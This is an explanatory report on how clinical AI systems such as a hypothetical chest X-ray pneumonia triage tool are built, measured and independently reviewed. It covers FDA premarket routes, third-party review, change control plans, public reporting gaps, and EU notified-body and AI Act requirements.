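# Independent review of medical AI algorithms and their training for regulatory compliance

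## How a clinical AI system is built and what independent review means

Clinical AI systems are computer programs that turn patient data into a medical output, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a warning. Most rely on machine learning, in which developers collect many examples with known answers and a training algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs come close to those answers. The resulting program can separate diseased lungs from healthy ones, for example, without anyone having written down the rule for doing so. If the program counts as a medical device, the maker usually needs the agreement of a regulator or an official assessor before selling it.

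Because a clinical AI product's behaviour comes from data, reading its program code reveals little about how it behaves. The choices that matter are made earlier, such as which patients to include, whose diagnoses to use, and which of many candidate models to keep. The company that makes these choices also writes the account of them, and independent review is an attempt to check that account from outside. This raises three questions. What would an outsider have to check in the data, the training and the finished model? What prevents such a check, given that companies guard trade secrets, hospitals guard patient records, and the model inside a product may belong to another firm? Who could do it?

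### From the X-ray archive to the market

Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags suspected pneumonia on the chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments, so that a radiologist reads the flagged films first. The company has to build a training pipeline, which covers every step from collecting data to a finished model: selecting, cleaning, labelling and splitting the data, training the model, choosing a version and testing it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national authorities try to align their approaches, describes these steps in its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The draft is advice to manufacturers and is not binding.

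The company decides what the software is for before it handles any data. Anghel, Anghel and colleagues (2026), in *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, recommend making this decision before choosing variables, because data good enough for diagnosis may be useless for predicting how a patient will fare. They also recommend settling the unit of analysis early, that is, whether one case is a patient, a visit or a single image. IMDRF adds that the company should choose the performance measures and pass marks before it has results. These decisions produce an intended-use statement and a test plan. Both are kept in the company's quality management system, the procedures and records a device maker uses to control its own work. Buyers will later see the intended use and perhaps nothing else from this stage.

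The next step is to collect the films. Suppose three hospitals agree to supply 200,000 of them. *How to apply evidence-based practice to the use of artificial intelligence*, a guide for radiologists, lists ethics, access, the database query, de-identification, transfer and quality control as the steps required. Along the way, someone must decide which films to leave out, and the exclusions can be drastic. *Superiority of Supervised Machine Learning on Reading Chest X-Rays* describes a study that screened 3,351 intensive-care patients at a Japanese hospital and kept only 380 films, each with a single clear diagnosis. That may suit a research question, but a product on sale will also have to read films with doubtful diagnoses, so a test that excludes them is easier than clinical use. The records from this stage are the ethics approval, the data agreement, the text of the query and, if the company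 is careful, a count of exclusions with reasons. Usually the hospitals keep the original films, the medical records behind them and the key that links each code number to a person. The company receives copies under code numbers, so it cannot check by itself whether patient 48,213 really had pneumonia.

Each case then needs a reference label, the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Developers can pay experts to provide these labels. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, three specialist chest radiologists each labelled the same 420 films, and the majority vote became the label. Few companies will pay for 200,000 films to be labelled this way. A cheaper method is to use software that extracts labels from the radiologists' original reports, as was done for CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to *Enhancing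 diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*, the software classified each finding mentioned in a report as positive, negative or uncertain, and chose positive where its rules gave no clear category.

A developer has to decide how to treat films labelled "uncertain". *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* counted them as negative. The pneumonia company could do the same, count them as positive, or drop them. Each choice defines pneumonia slightly differently, and the model will reproduce that definition. The records for this step are the labelling instructions, the names and qualifications of the readers, their individual votes and the rule for settling disagreements. If the company hired a labelling firm, the firm may never have passed on the individual votes.

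Once the films are labelled, the company divides them into three sets. The standard definitions come from the glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices. Developers use the training set to build the model, mainly to set its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They use the validation set to compare a small number of trained candidates and pick one. They keep the test set away from the model until the end and use it to estimate performance. In device regulation, however, "validation" means evidence that a finished product meets the requirements of its intended use. The FDA therefore calls the middle set tuning data, and "tuning set" is the safer name. A company that reports good results "on validation data" may be referring to a proper test or to the films it used to choose the model.

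Developers should split films into training, tuning and test sets by patient, not by film. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* also used MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection of 215,187 films from 62,094 people, or three to four films each on average. It split the collection by patient into 153,255 training, 18,139 tuning and 43,793 test films. Splitting the films at random would have put many of the same patients in both the training and test sets, a form of data leakage (information reaching the model in training that it should not have). The record of the split is a list that assigns every patient code to a set. An auditor would particularly want this list, which the company holds.

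During training, a program runs films through the model, measures the gap between output and label with a formula called the loss function, shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and starts again. Engineers repeat this process with different designs and settings and compare the results on the tuning set. They watch for overfitting, in which a model learns incidental features of the training films along with signs of the disease and does poorly on new films. The model produces a score, say between 0 and 1, so they also choose the threshold at which a score raises a flag. If hospital computers are slow, engineers may also compress the model, in which case the compressed version is the one that needs testing.

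Training leaves behind code, settings, weights and a log of every run. The log should include abandoned runs, because an auditor who sees only the final model cannot tell how many candidates were compared or which images were used to compare them. The company holds all of this material and guards it closely. If the company started from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt, the supplier holds the records of the earlier training, and the company may never have seen them.

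Then the engineers freeze the model and run it on the test set. A stricter company adds external validation, which tests the model on patients from places or periods not used in development, here perhaps a fourth hospital. IMDRF distinguishes this from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device, its users and how it fits into their working day. A correct flag doesn't help the patient if the radiologist ignores it. The company writes a test report but keeps the score for each film on its servers unless somebody asks for it. Anyone with those scores could recompute the report's figures.

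Finally, the company assembles a file and submits it to the FDA or, in Europe, to a notified body, a usually private organisation that a European state has designated to assess products before sale. The hospital that buys the software gets instructions for use and possibly a model card, a short structured report on the model, its intended setting and its test results. From the first day of use, the hospital also collects new data: films from its own scanners, the software's output on each, and the radiologists' eventual conclusions. The manufacturer is legally required to monitor the product, but IMDRF notes that it may depend on the hospital to collect much of the data. The evidence about one piece of software is now spread across the company, the three hospitals that supplied data, every customer, and perhaps a labelling firm and a model supplier.

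### Measuring performance

Suppose the external test uses 1,000 films, of which 100 show pneumonia according to the reference label, and suppose it comes out like this:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of pneumonia films that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of films without pneumonia that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. A radiologist looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, which is only 90 of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged films that are free of pneumonia, is 810 of 820, or about 99%. Accuracy, the share of all films that the software gets right, is 90%, but software that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy.

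Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a clinic where 20 films in 1,000 show pneumonia, it will raise 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value will drop to about 16%. A predictive value is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor also gives the disease frequency behind it.

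Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the software catch more pneumonia but also raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without pneumonia, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give about 0.5. The test above contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so if there were no ties, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean the pneumonia film scored higher in 85,500 of them.

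The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the films. If the company halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, even though a film that used to score 0.8 would now score 0.4. A high AUROC therefore does not show whether the company chose a sensible threshold or whether the model is well calibrated. In the FDA glossary's example, calibration means that of 100 patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk of breast cancer, about 20 have it.

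Every cell in the table also depends on the reference label. Whoever labelled the cases may have been wrong about some of the ten missed pneumonias and some of the 90 hits.

### Who reviews, and what they review

NTIA's *Glossary of terms*, from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance, process or both against transparent criteria. It treats conformity assessment, the demonstration that a product or process fulfils specified requirements, as something narrower. (In Europe the term also names the official procedure that a device goes through before sale.)

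People usually sort audits by who conducts them. *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), defines the first party as an organisation auditing itself, the second as a customer auditing its supplier, and the third as an independent body. Other definitions differ. NTIA calls an auditor under contract a second party. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts any assessor as third-party if they are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include an employee of the same company who works on another team. For medical software, it is more useful to apply the stricter sense, in which an independent, or third-party, audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone who did not build, sell or buy the system.

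The developer of a clinical AI system has full access to it and can fix the problems it finds. But NTIA's *Independent evaluations* notes that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and that pressure to make internal reviews public could make those reviews less rigorous. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) points out that a hospital using the system cannot modify the model but can limit its use, add human oversight or withdraw it. The hospital also knows its own patients and working routines, but having just paid for the software, it may want a favorable result. A third party has neither the developer's stake nor the hospital's, but it starts without the access that either of them has.

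The scope of an audit matters at least as much as who conducts it. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, define an audit as a detailed assessment of a tool at one or more steps of its life cycle. Under this definition, a company can truthfully call its software audited even if the auditor examined only one step out of seven.

An audit of the management system examines how the company works. The auditor, often using the international standard ISO 13485, checks that the company has procedures for design changes, suppliers, complaints and so on, and that staff follow them. Suppose the labelling procedure tells staff to count every uncertain report as negative. If they do so and sign the forms, the company passes, even though the software misses faint early pneumonias because films showing them were labelled as healthy in the training data.

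A reviewer of the document file assesses one product as its maker describes it. The reviewer can find gaps, contradictions and claims that the reported tests do not support, but not a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the file. For example, if an engineer divided the films at random but the file describes a division by patient, a reviewer reading only the file would not see the error.

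To catch that, someone has to audit the training process by checking the patient lists, code and logs that underlie the file. Comparing two lists of patient codes is quick once the auditor has them. But even a flawless training process can produce a model that fails at a hospital whose portable scanners produce images unlike any in the training set.

That failure shows up in an audit of behaviour, in which the auditor feeds films to the finished model and compares its output with good labels. This requires only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that black-box access gives most of the benefit of white-box access, which also opens the model's parameters and internal computations. They also argue that the full training data are a low priority, because errors on training films have little to do with errors in use. This is convincing for a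 hospital that wants to know how the software errs on its own patients, but less so for someone who has to judge whether the developer's published figures are credible. Liu and colleagues do want a datasheet on how the data were produced and a diagram of every processing step.

They also count a right answer reached for the wrong reason as an error. Their example is a skin-cancer model that might respond to the surgeon's ink marks instead of the lesion. Such a model will do well in a behavioural test as long as the test images have the same marks.

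A behavioural result also applies only to the version the auditor tested. If the company ships an update the following month, the old figures are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the company controls its changes well, which the management-system audit examines. In *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers and official documents and found no formal requirement for how often internal or external audits should take place, and no harmonised guidance on which roles an audit team must fill.

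## What the FDA and other American authorities examine

Software that reads X-rays for signs of disease is a medical device under American law, so the pneumonia company has to go through the FDA before selling it in the United States. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 6 authorisations in 2015 and 223 in 2023.

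### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most AI devices so far fall into class II and reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. The two products must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new one less safe or effective. The older product is called the predicate. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), it can be a conventional device without AI, as long as the new product's AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

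A maker whose low- or moderate-risk product is the first of its kind has no predicate, but it can file a De Novo request instead. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and usually attaches special controls, which are requirements that apply to every later product of that type. Later makers can then use the 510(k) route with the first product as their predicate. For example, the FDA granted a De Novo request in 2018 for ContaCT, software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes on brain scans, and makers of other triage software have since cited it as a predicate.

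Class III devices need premarket approval. The maker must provide evidence, normally clinical, that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Few AI products have gone through this process.

The pneumonia company would almost certainly file a 510(k) and name earlier triage software as its predicate. The reviewer would decide whether the new software is as safe and effective as the old. The company may never have to study whether the software improves outcomes for patients in emergency departments.

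### What the company submits

The January 2025 draft is the FDA's fullest account of what an AI submission should contain, but it has not been finalized. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finishing the guidance is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will only make recommendations, and companies may take other approaches. FDA officials sometimes use firmer language. Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, for example, told MedTech Dive that all AI algorithms "are required" to be trained on data reflecting the intended population.

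The FDA asks which hospitals supplied the cases, over what period, under what inclusion rules, and how the company divided them into training, tuning and test sets. The company should also explain how it kept the test set away from its developers. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the agency suggests at least three geographically diverse American sites. If the company relies on data from foreign patients, it should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

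Under the draft, a company may remove duplicate, incorrect or incomplete records from its training set, but it should process the test set only in ways that match the data the software will receive in use. If the company dropped every blurred film from the test set, emergency departments could not reproduce the sensitivity it measured.

The FDA also looks closely at the reference label. If clinicians supplied it, the company should state how many there were, their qualifications, what information they could see, whether they worked independently, how much they differed, and how the company settled disagreements. The FDA also asks how uncertain the label is, so the pneumonia company would need to report how often its clinicians disagreed about whether a film showed pneumonia.

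The description of the model should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. It covers the architecture, inputs, loss function, training settings and how the company chose its threshold. If the company started from a model that someone else had trained, it should explain how it obtained the model and name the data used for that earlier training, which many companies would have to ask their supplier about.

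For the final test, the FDA asks for a protocol with success criteria fixed in advance, a justified sample size and results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and make of equipment. A subgroup has to be large enough for a statistically firm result only if the company makes a specific claim about it. The test may include too few women over 80, for example, to detect anything but a gross failure in that group. The company must also identify the version it tested and explain any difference from the one it will release.

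A standalone test is often not enough. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares how doctors perform with and without the software. Software that does well alone can still add little in such a study, because doctors ignore it or already catch the same cases.

Labelling, which in device law includes instructions and on-screen information as well as packaging, should give users the information they need to use the device safely. The FDA suggests a model card. *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (Lenz, 2025) lists the contents the agency recommends: the device's identity, regulatory status, use, performance, limitations and risks, and the data behind it. Lenz, writing for a law firm that represents device makers, welcomed having the expectations in writing because companies had been getting long and surprising requests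 for more information. However, Lenz called the level of detail "extensive and burdensome".

### Description and inspection

Most items on the FDA's lists begin with "a description of" or "an explanation of", so the reviewer works mainly from the maker's account. The reviewer would need the underlying records to confirm it.

| What the reviewer wants to know | What the company submits under the draft | What would confirm it |
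|---|---|---|
| Did the same patients appear in training and testing? | A description of the split and of the controls on the test set | The two lists of patient codes |
| Who decided which films show pneumonia? | The reading protocol, the readers' qualifications and a measure of their disagreement | Each reader's individual answers |
| Did developers adjust the model after seeing test results? | The version history and the test protocol | The complete log of training and test runs |
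| Are the performance figures right? | The study report | The score and label for every film, or a working copy of the software with fresh films |

FDA reviewers can ask for more information before they decide, including results for each case. FDA investigators can also visit a manufacturer and examine the records that the quality rules require. Since February 2026, those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices. But the FDA generally does not assess compliance with the rules when it reviews a 510(k), so a company can get clearance before any inspector has visited.

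If an inspector comes, they will usually audit the management system. They could also ask for the patient lists and compare them, but the ordinary 510(k) process doesn't require this. For most AI devices, the FDA therefore bases its decision on a careful reading of the maker's account, backed by legal penalties for false statements and the possibility of an inspection. The public sees less than the FDA does because the agency withholds trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

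### The accredited reviewers

American law already lets private organisations review some devices. The FDA tried the idea in a 1996 pilot, and Congress made it permanent the following year. Under the Third-Party Review Program, an accredited organisation does the main review of a 510(k) and the FDA takes the final decision. The FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program and Third Party Emergency Use Authorization* (2024) sets out the procedure:

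1. The maker chooses an accredited organisation, sends it the submission and pays it directly. It owes the FDA no fee.
2. The organisation checks that the device type is eligible and that it has the right expertise. It should also check that the maker has not already tried another reviewer, since companies might otherwise shop for the most lenient one.
3. A product specialist leads the review, with outside experts if necessary, and can consult the FDA early about current standards. If something is missing, the organisation asks the maker for it.
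4. A second person, the final reviewer, checks the work. The organisation then sends the FDA the submission, its own review and a recommendation.
5. The FDA has 30 calendar days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for answers. Its questions go to the organisation, which passes them on to the maker.

Accredited reviewers apply the same criteria as FDA staff, and the agency wants to stop routinely repeating their work. It re-reviews a file if the reviewing organisation has applied the criteria wrongly or documented its review badly. Accreditation lasts three years.

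About half of all 510(k)s qualify for third-party review, according to the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program*, but few makers use it. 510k Database's unofficial *Third-Party Review* counts 3,434 third-party files among 166,200 submissions since 1980, or about 2.1%. The true rate of use is somewhat higher because that total includes some 16 years before the programme existed, but recent volume is only 54 to 68 files a year.

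The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers the three fiscal years from October 2022 to September 2025, in which the agency accepted 77, 68 and 67 third-party submissions. Two companies handled 204 of these 212 submissions. By the time of the report, 194 had reached an outcome, and the third-party reviewers had recommended clearance for all of them. The FDA cleared 170 and refused 5, makers or reviewers withdrew 15, and 4 ended in some other way.

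The private reviewers, who are paid by the makers, gave favourable recommendations in all 194 cases. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it may seem, because the report counts only files that reached the FDA. A reviewer who finds a serious gap can send the maker back to fill it, and a maker who can't may give up before the file reaches the FDA. The FDA's own decisions are more informative. It agreed with the recommendation in 170 of the 175 cases where it ruled on equivalence, although it made 48 requests for more information. The report does not include how many files the private reviewers turned away or sent back, which one would need to know to judge how strict they are.

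The programme's selling point is speed, but its record is mixed. In fiscal 2024 the FDA took an average of 29 days for its part, while the whole process averaged 149 days from the day the reviewer received the file. The overall average for fiscal 2025 was 113 days, but it will probably rise because 17 files were still waiting for a decision.

The programme currently matters little for AI. The statute excludes Class III devices, and the FDA also considers a device type unsuitable if it is novel or if its review needs several kinds of expertise. Its example of the second case is a multi-reader clinical study, which is the usual evidence for AI that helps doctors read images. The FDA database lists one large category, AI software for processing radiological images, as "Not Third Party Eligible". Even if the agency opened these categories, an accredited reviewer would only add a second check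 of the maker's description, working from the same submission the FDA gets now, without the patient lists or training logs.

### Approving changes in advance

A 510(k) clears a device in its current form. Makers of AI software want to retrain it, but a significant change would normally need a new submission. Since 2022 the law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without another submission. The changes must stay within the plan, and the device must remain safe and effective.

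The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers all three routes to market. It also deals with labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan has three parts. The first lists the intended modifications. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each one. The third, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

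If the pneumonia company plans to retrain its model once a year with films from new makes of portable scanner, a reviewer should first check that the plan is specific. A goal such as "extend to portable scanners, for adults in emergency departments" can be tested, whereas "improve performance" would permit almost anything. The reviewer should then ask where the new films will come from and who will label them, because they may be labelled less carefully than the first set.

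The test rules matter most because the FDA will not review the results before release. Suppose the plan allows release if the new version flags at least 88 of 100 pneumonia films. A version whose true sensitivity has fallen to 85% would still pass by luck about one time in four. If the engineers can try four such versions and release any that passes, the chance that at least one passes rises to about two in three, assuming their errors are independent. The reviewer should therefore look for a larger test set, a limit on the number of attempts, and fresh test films each year. Fresh films are needed because a team that keeps testing on the same ones gradually fits its algorithm to them.

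The plan should also set pass marks for specificity and for important subgroups, because a new version could otherwise improve on portable scanners while getting worse on everything else. Finally, it should include procedures for telling hospitals what has changed and for restoring the old version if the new one performs worse than expected. Such a plan is harder to review than a single model because the reviewer is approving a procedure that the company will apply to data that do not yet exist.

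### What the public record shows

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence after most authorisations. Hospitals and researchers depend on these summaries, and several teams have reviewed their contents.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126, the reported evaluation used only retrospective data, meaning cases collected before the test. For 93, the public documents did not report an evaluation at more than one site, so a buyer reading them cannot tell whether the software has worked outside the hospital where its makers tested it.

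In a later and larger survey, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues read the summaries of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Only 46.1% gave detailed results of the performance studies. Missing ages matter for a chest X-ray product, for example, because a model tested mostly on people in their forties may do poorly on emergency patients in their eighties.

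Zhang and colleagues repeat the widely quoted figures that about 43% of FDA-authorised AI devices lack clinical validation data and only 28% have been tested prospectively. These match the results of *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 devices. Another 148 had been validated prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials. A company may have given the FDA a study that never appeared in the public summary or in a journal, so the 43% is the share of devices for which outsiders can find no clinical validation, and the share that nobody tested on patient data must be smaller.

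In the draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to put much more in the summary: the size and source of the development and test data, the patients' demographics, how the company kept the two sets apart, and how it will update the model.

Recalls show what went wrong after devices were sold. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

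An early recall suggests a fault that better testing before sale might have caught, but the FDA's list of AI devices includes scanners and other hardware with some AI inside, and a recall of such a machine may have nothing to do with its model. The absence of a recall is also weak evidence that a model works well. A company recalls a product when somebody notices a problem, and a model that misses slightly more pneumonias in one group of patients could run for years undetected.

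### What device review leaves out

Much clinical software never reaches the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must give recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and must let that professional independently review the basis for them. It must not analyse medical images, which rules out the pneumonia product. A program that reads a patient's record and suggests an antibiotic might qualify.

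The FDA interprets these conditions in guidance, and the January 2026 version is more permissive than the previous one. The agency used to consider software a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent approach in such cases as somewhat deregulatory.

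The exclusion assumes that the doctor can do the checking. That is reasonable for a program that applies a published dosing rule and shows the kidney function on which the dose depends. With a model trained on 300,000 records, the doctor may see which facts about the patient the model used, but cannot see whether the training labels were wrong. The FDA applies enforcement discretion to other low-risk software, such as medication reminders. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), the agency expects neither a premarket submission nor registration for such software.

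RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Gottlieb thinks these systems need some oversight, but not the same regulation as commercial devices.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology runs a certification scheme for electronic health record software, and most American hospitals use certified products. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, requires a developer that supplies a predictive tool with its certified software to show users 31 items of information about the tool, whether or not the tool is a medical device. These items include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the inclusion criteria and representativeness of the training data, measures of performance and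 fairness, external validation, and a schedule for updates.

The developer must disclose information about the tool, but no official tests it. For some items, including external validation, the developer may answer that no information is available. If a hospital installs a model from another company, the record-software developer must provide space for the same information but need not obtain it. Even so, a hospital can learn from the 31 items that a sepsis predictor has never been tested externally, which it might otherwise discover only after buying the tool. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements as part of a larger deregulation package called HTI-5. If they were removed, a hospital that wanted the information would have to negotiate for it in the contract.

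Software that insurers use to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and therefore covered, is even further removed from device review. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires these tools to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not solely group data. Under the law, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and insurers must periodically review the tools' performance.

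The same law lets the state department that supervises the insurer inspect the tool. This gives officials a stronger starting point than readers of a 510(k) summary have. But the law does not specify whether officials can inspect the training data, the model's parameters or a sample of past decisions, and it gives patients and outside researchers no access. State insurance law largely does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, so many Californians' claims are not covered by this law.

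### Lighter or stricter review before sale

Some companies want to file fewer premarket submissions. The radiology-AI company Harrison.ai has petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software under certain conditions. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a vendor with an earlier 510(k) clearance could add new capabilities without filing again if it agreed to study them after sale. A company that has had ten products cleared has shown that it can run a proper test, and each repeat delays hospitals' access to the software by months. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to a discussion paper that the FDA (2026) issued in August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that rules for generative AI products could delay patients' access and discourage investment if they are too strict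 or too lax.

Some people want more oversight because an AI device's performance can change after it is sold. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the new legal powers it needs for AI devices. Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it has adequate powers to monitor devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service. Others think the existing law is flexible enough.

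Although an earlier clearance is good evidence about a company's methods, it is weak evidence about its next model. Software that detects pneumonia well may detect collapsed lungs poorly, and the only way to know is to test it on X-rays of collapsed lungs. The case for exemption therefore depends on whether studies after sale will be done and will catch the problems a premarket test would have caught.

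Monitoring the pneumonia software means finding the 10 films in 1,000 that it fails to flag. A radiologist will read those films eventually, but somebody at the hospital has to compare the radiologist's conclusion with the software's output and send the result to the company. The FDA currently does not generally require a 510(k) to include a plan for such monitoring, unless the rules for that device type call for one. If the agency drops the premarket test without requiring that comparison, the missed cases may never be counted.

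## What notified bodies examine in Europe

To sell its pneumonia software in the European Union, the company needs a CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU law. The EU has no central agency like the FDA that reviews devices before sale. For most medical software, the company chooses and pays a notified body to carry out the conformity assessment and issue a certificate. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the mark itself. According to the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules, there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices and 19 for laboratory tests.

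### How device certification works

The main law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. The EU passed it after a French company certified by a notified body was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. Higher classes get closer review, while makers of most class I products certify themselves. The pneumonia company would probably argue for class IIa, because its software only changes the order in which a radiologist reads the films. The notified body might reply that a patient whose film goes to the back of the queue can deteriorate badly.

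Under the usual procedure, auditors from the notified body visit the company and examine its quality management system. The notified body's product reviewers read the technical documentation, which contains the device description, risk analysis, test results and clinical evaluation. If the documentation leaves a question open, the reviewers can ask for more evidence or more tests.

Notified bodies don't always review every device's technical file before the device goes on sale. For class IIa, the law requires them to review the file of at least one representative device in each category, and for class IIb at least one in each narrower group. They review further samples in later years. If a company that makes pneumonia software already sells software that detects fractures, the notified body might review the fracture file first and the pneumonia file some years later. After certification,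 auditors visit the company at least once a year, and they also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

Outsiders learn less from this process than from the American one. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A hospital that wants to know how a class IIa product was tested has to ask the manufacturer.

### The reviewers' questionnaire

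The MDR has requirements for software development, risk management and testing, but none specifically for training data. Niemiec, Davis and Hauglid (2026) point out in *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias in medical AI?* that the MDR covers dataset quality only implicitly, because a model trained on poor data may fail the general requirements for safety and performance. Notified bodies therefore had to work out for themselves what to ask. Their German association, IG-NB, wrote a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, and the European association, Team-NB, published its own version in 2024.

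The questions cover a product from its intended use to monitoring after sale. Reviewers ask where the company's data came from, which rules it used to include or exclude cases, why it thinks it has enough cases, and how well they match the intended patients. They also ask how the company established the correct labels, and what instructions and qualifications the labellers had. The questions about training include how the company separated training, tuning and test data, why it chose a type of model, which performance measures it used, and how it recorded which version of the data and code produced which model.

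A reviewer who works through this list with the pneumonia company should learn that it counted uncertain reports as negative, and can then ask whether the software therefore misses faint early pneumonias. This makes the review more useful than an audit that only checks whether staff followed the labelling procedure.

However, the questionnaire is not law, and it concentrates on the company's processes. Most answers will be descriptions and justifications, the same kind of evidence the FDA gets. A reviewer who doubts an answer can ask for the records behind it, but the MDR does not expressly entitle the reviewer to the training set.

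The questionnaire also separates locked models, which do not change after release, from models that continue to learn in use. It treats locked models as certifiable in principle. A model that keeps learning is a problem because the notified body would be certifying behaviour that nobody has tested yet, so the maker must show that it can keep the model within limits it has validated.

### What the AI Act adds

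In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which covers AI in many fields and sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A medical AI product is high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this includes the vast majority of AI-enabled devices and excludes mainly those that their makers may certify themselves.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to have suitable practices for design choices, for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and for finding gaps in them. The company must also examine the data for biases that could harm patients or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. The training, validation and test sets (the Act uses "validation" for tuning data) must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also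 take account of the setting in which people will use the system. For example, if the three hospitals that supplied the films are all large university hospitals, a reviewer could ask what the company did about the older scanners and different patients at small district hospitals.

The term "sufficiently representative" is open to dispute. Niemiec and colleagues note that it may be unclear which patient characteristics developers should consider, and that experts disagree about whether developers should routinely report ethnicity. European standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. But the standards are late. Until they are available, each notified body has to decide what is sufficient, and different bodies may decide differently.

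The company must also comply with data protection law, which is separate from Article 10. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) gives the example of a dataset that a company obtains and processes lawfully but that still fails Article 10 because it is not representative enough. A notified body therefore can't accept a hospital's data agreement as evidence that the data meet Article 10.

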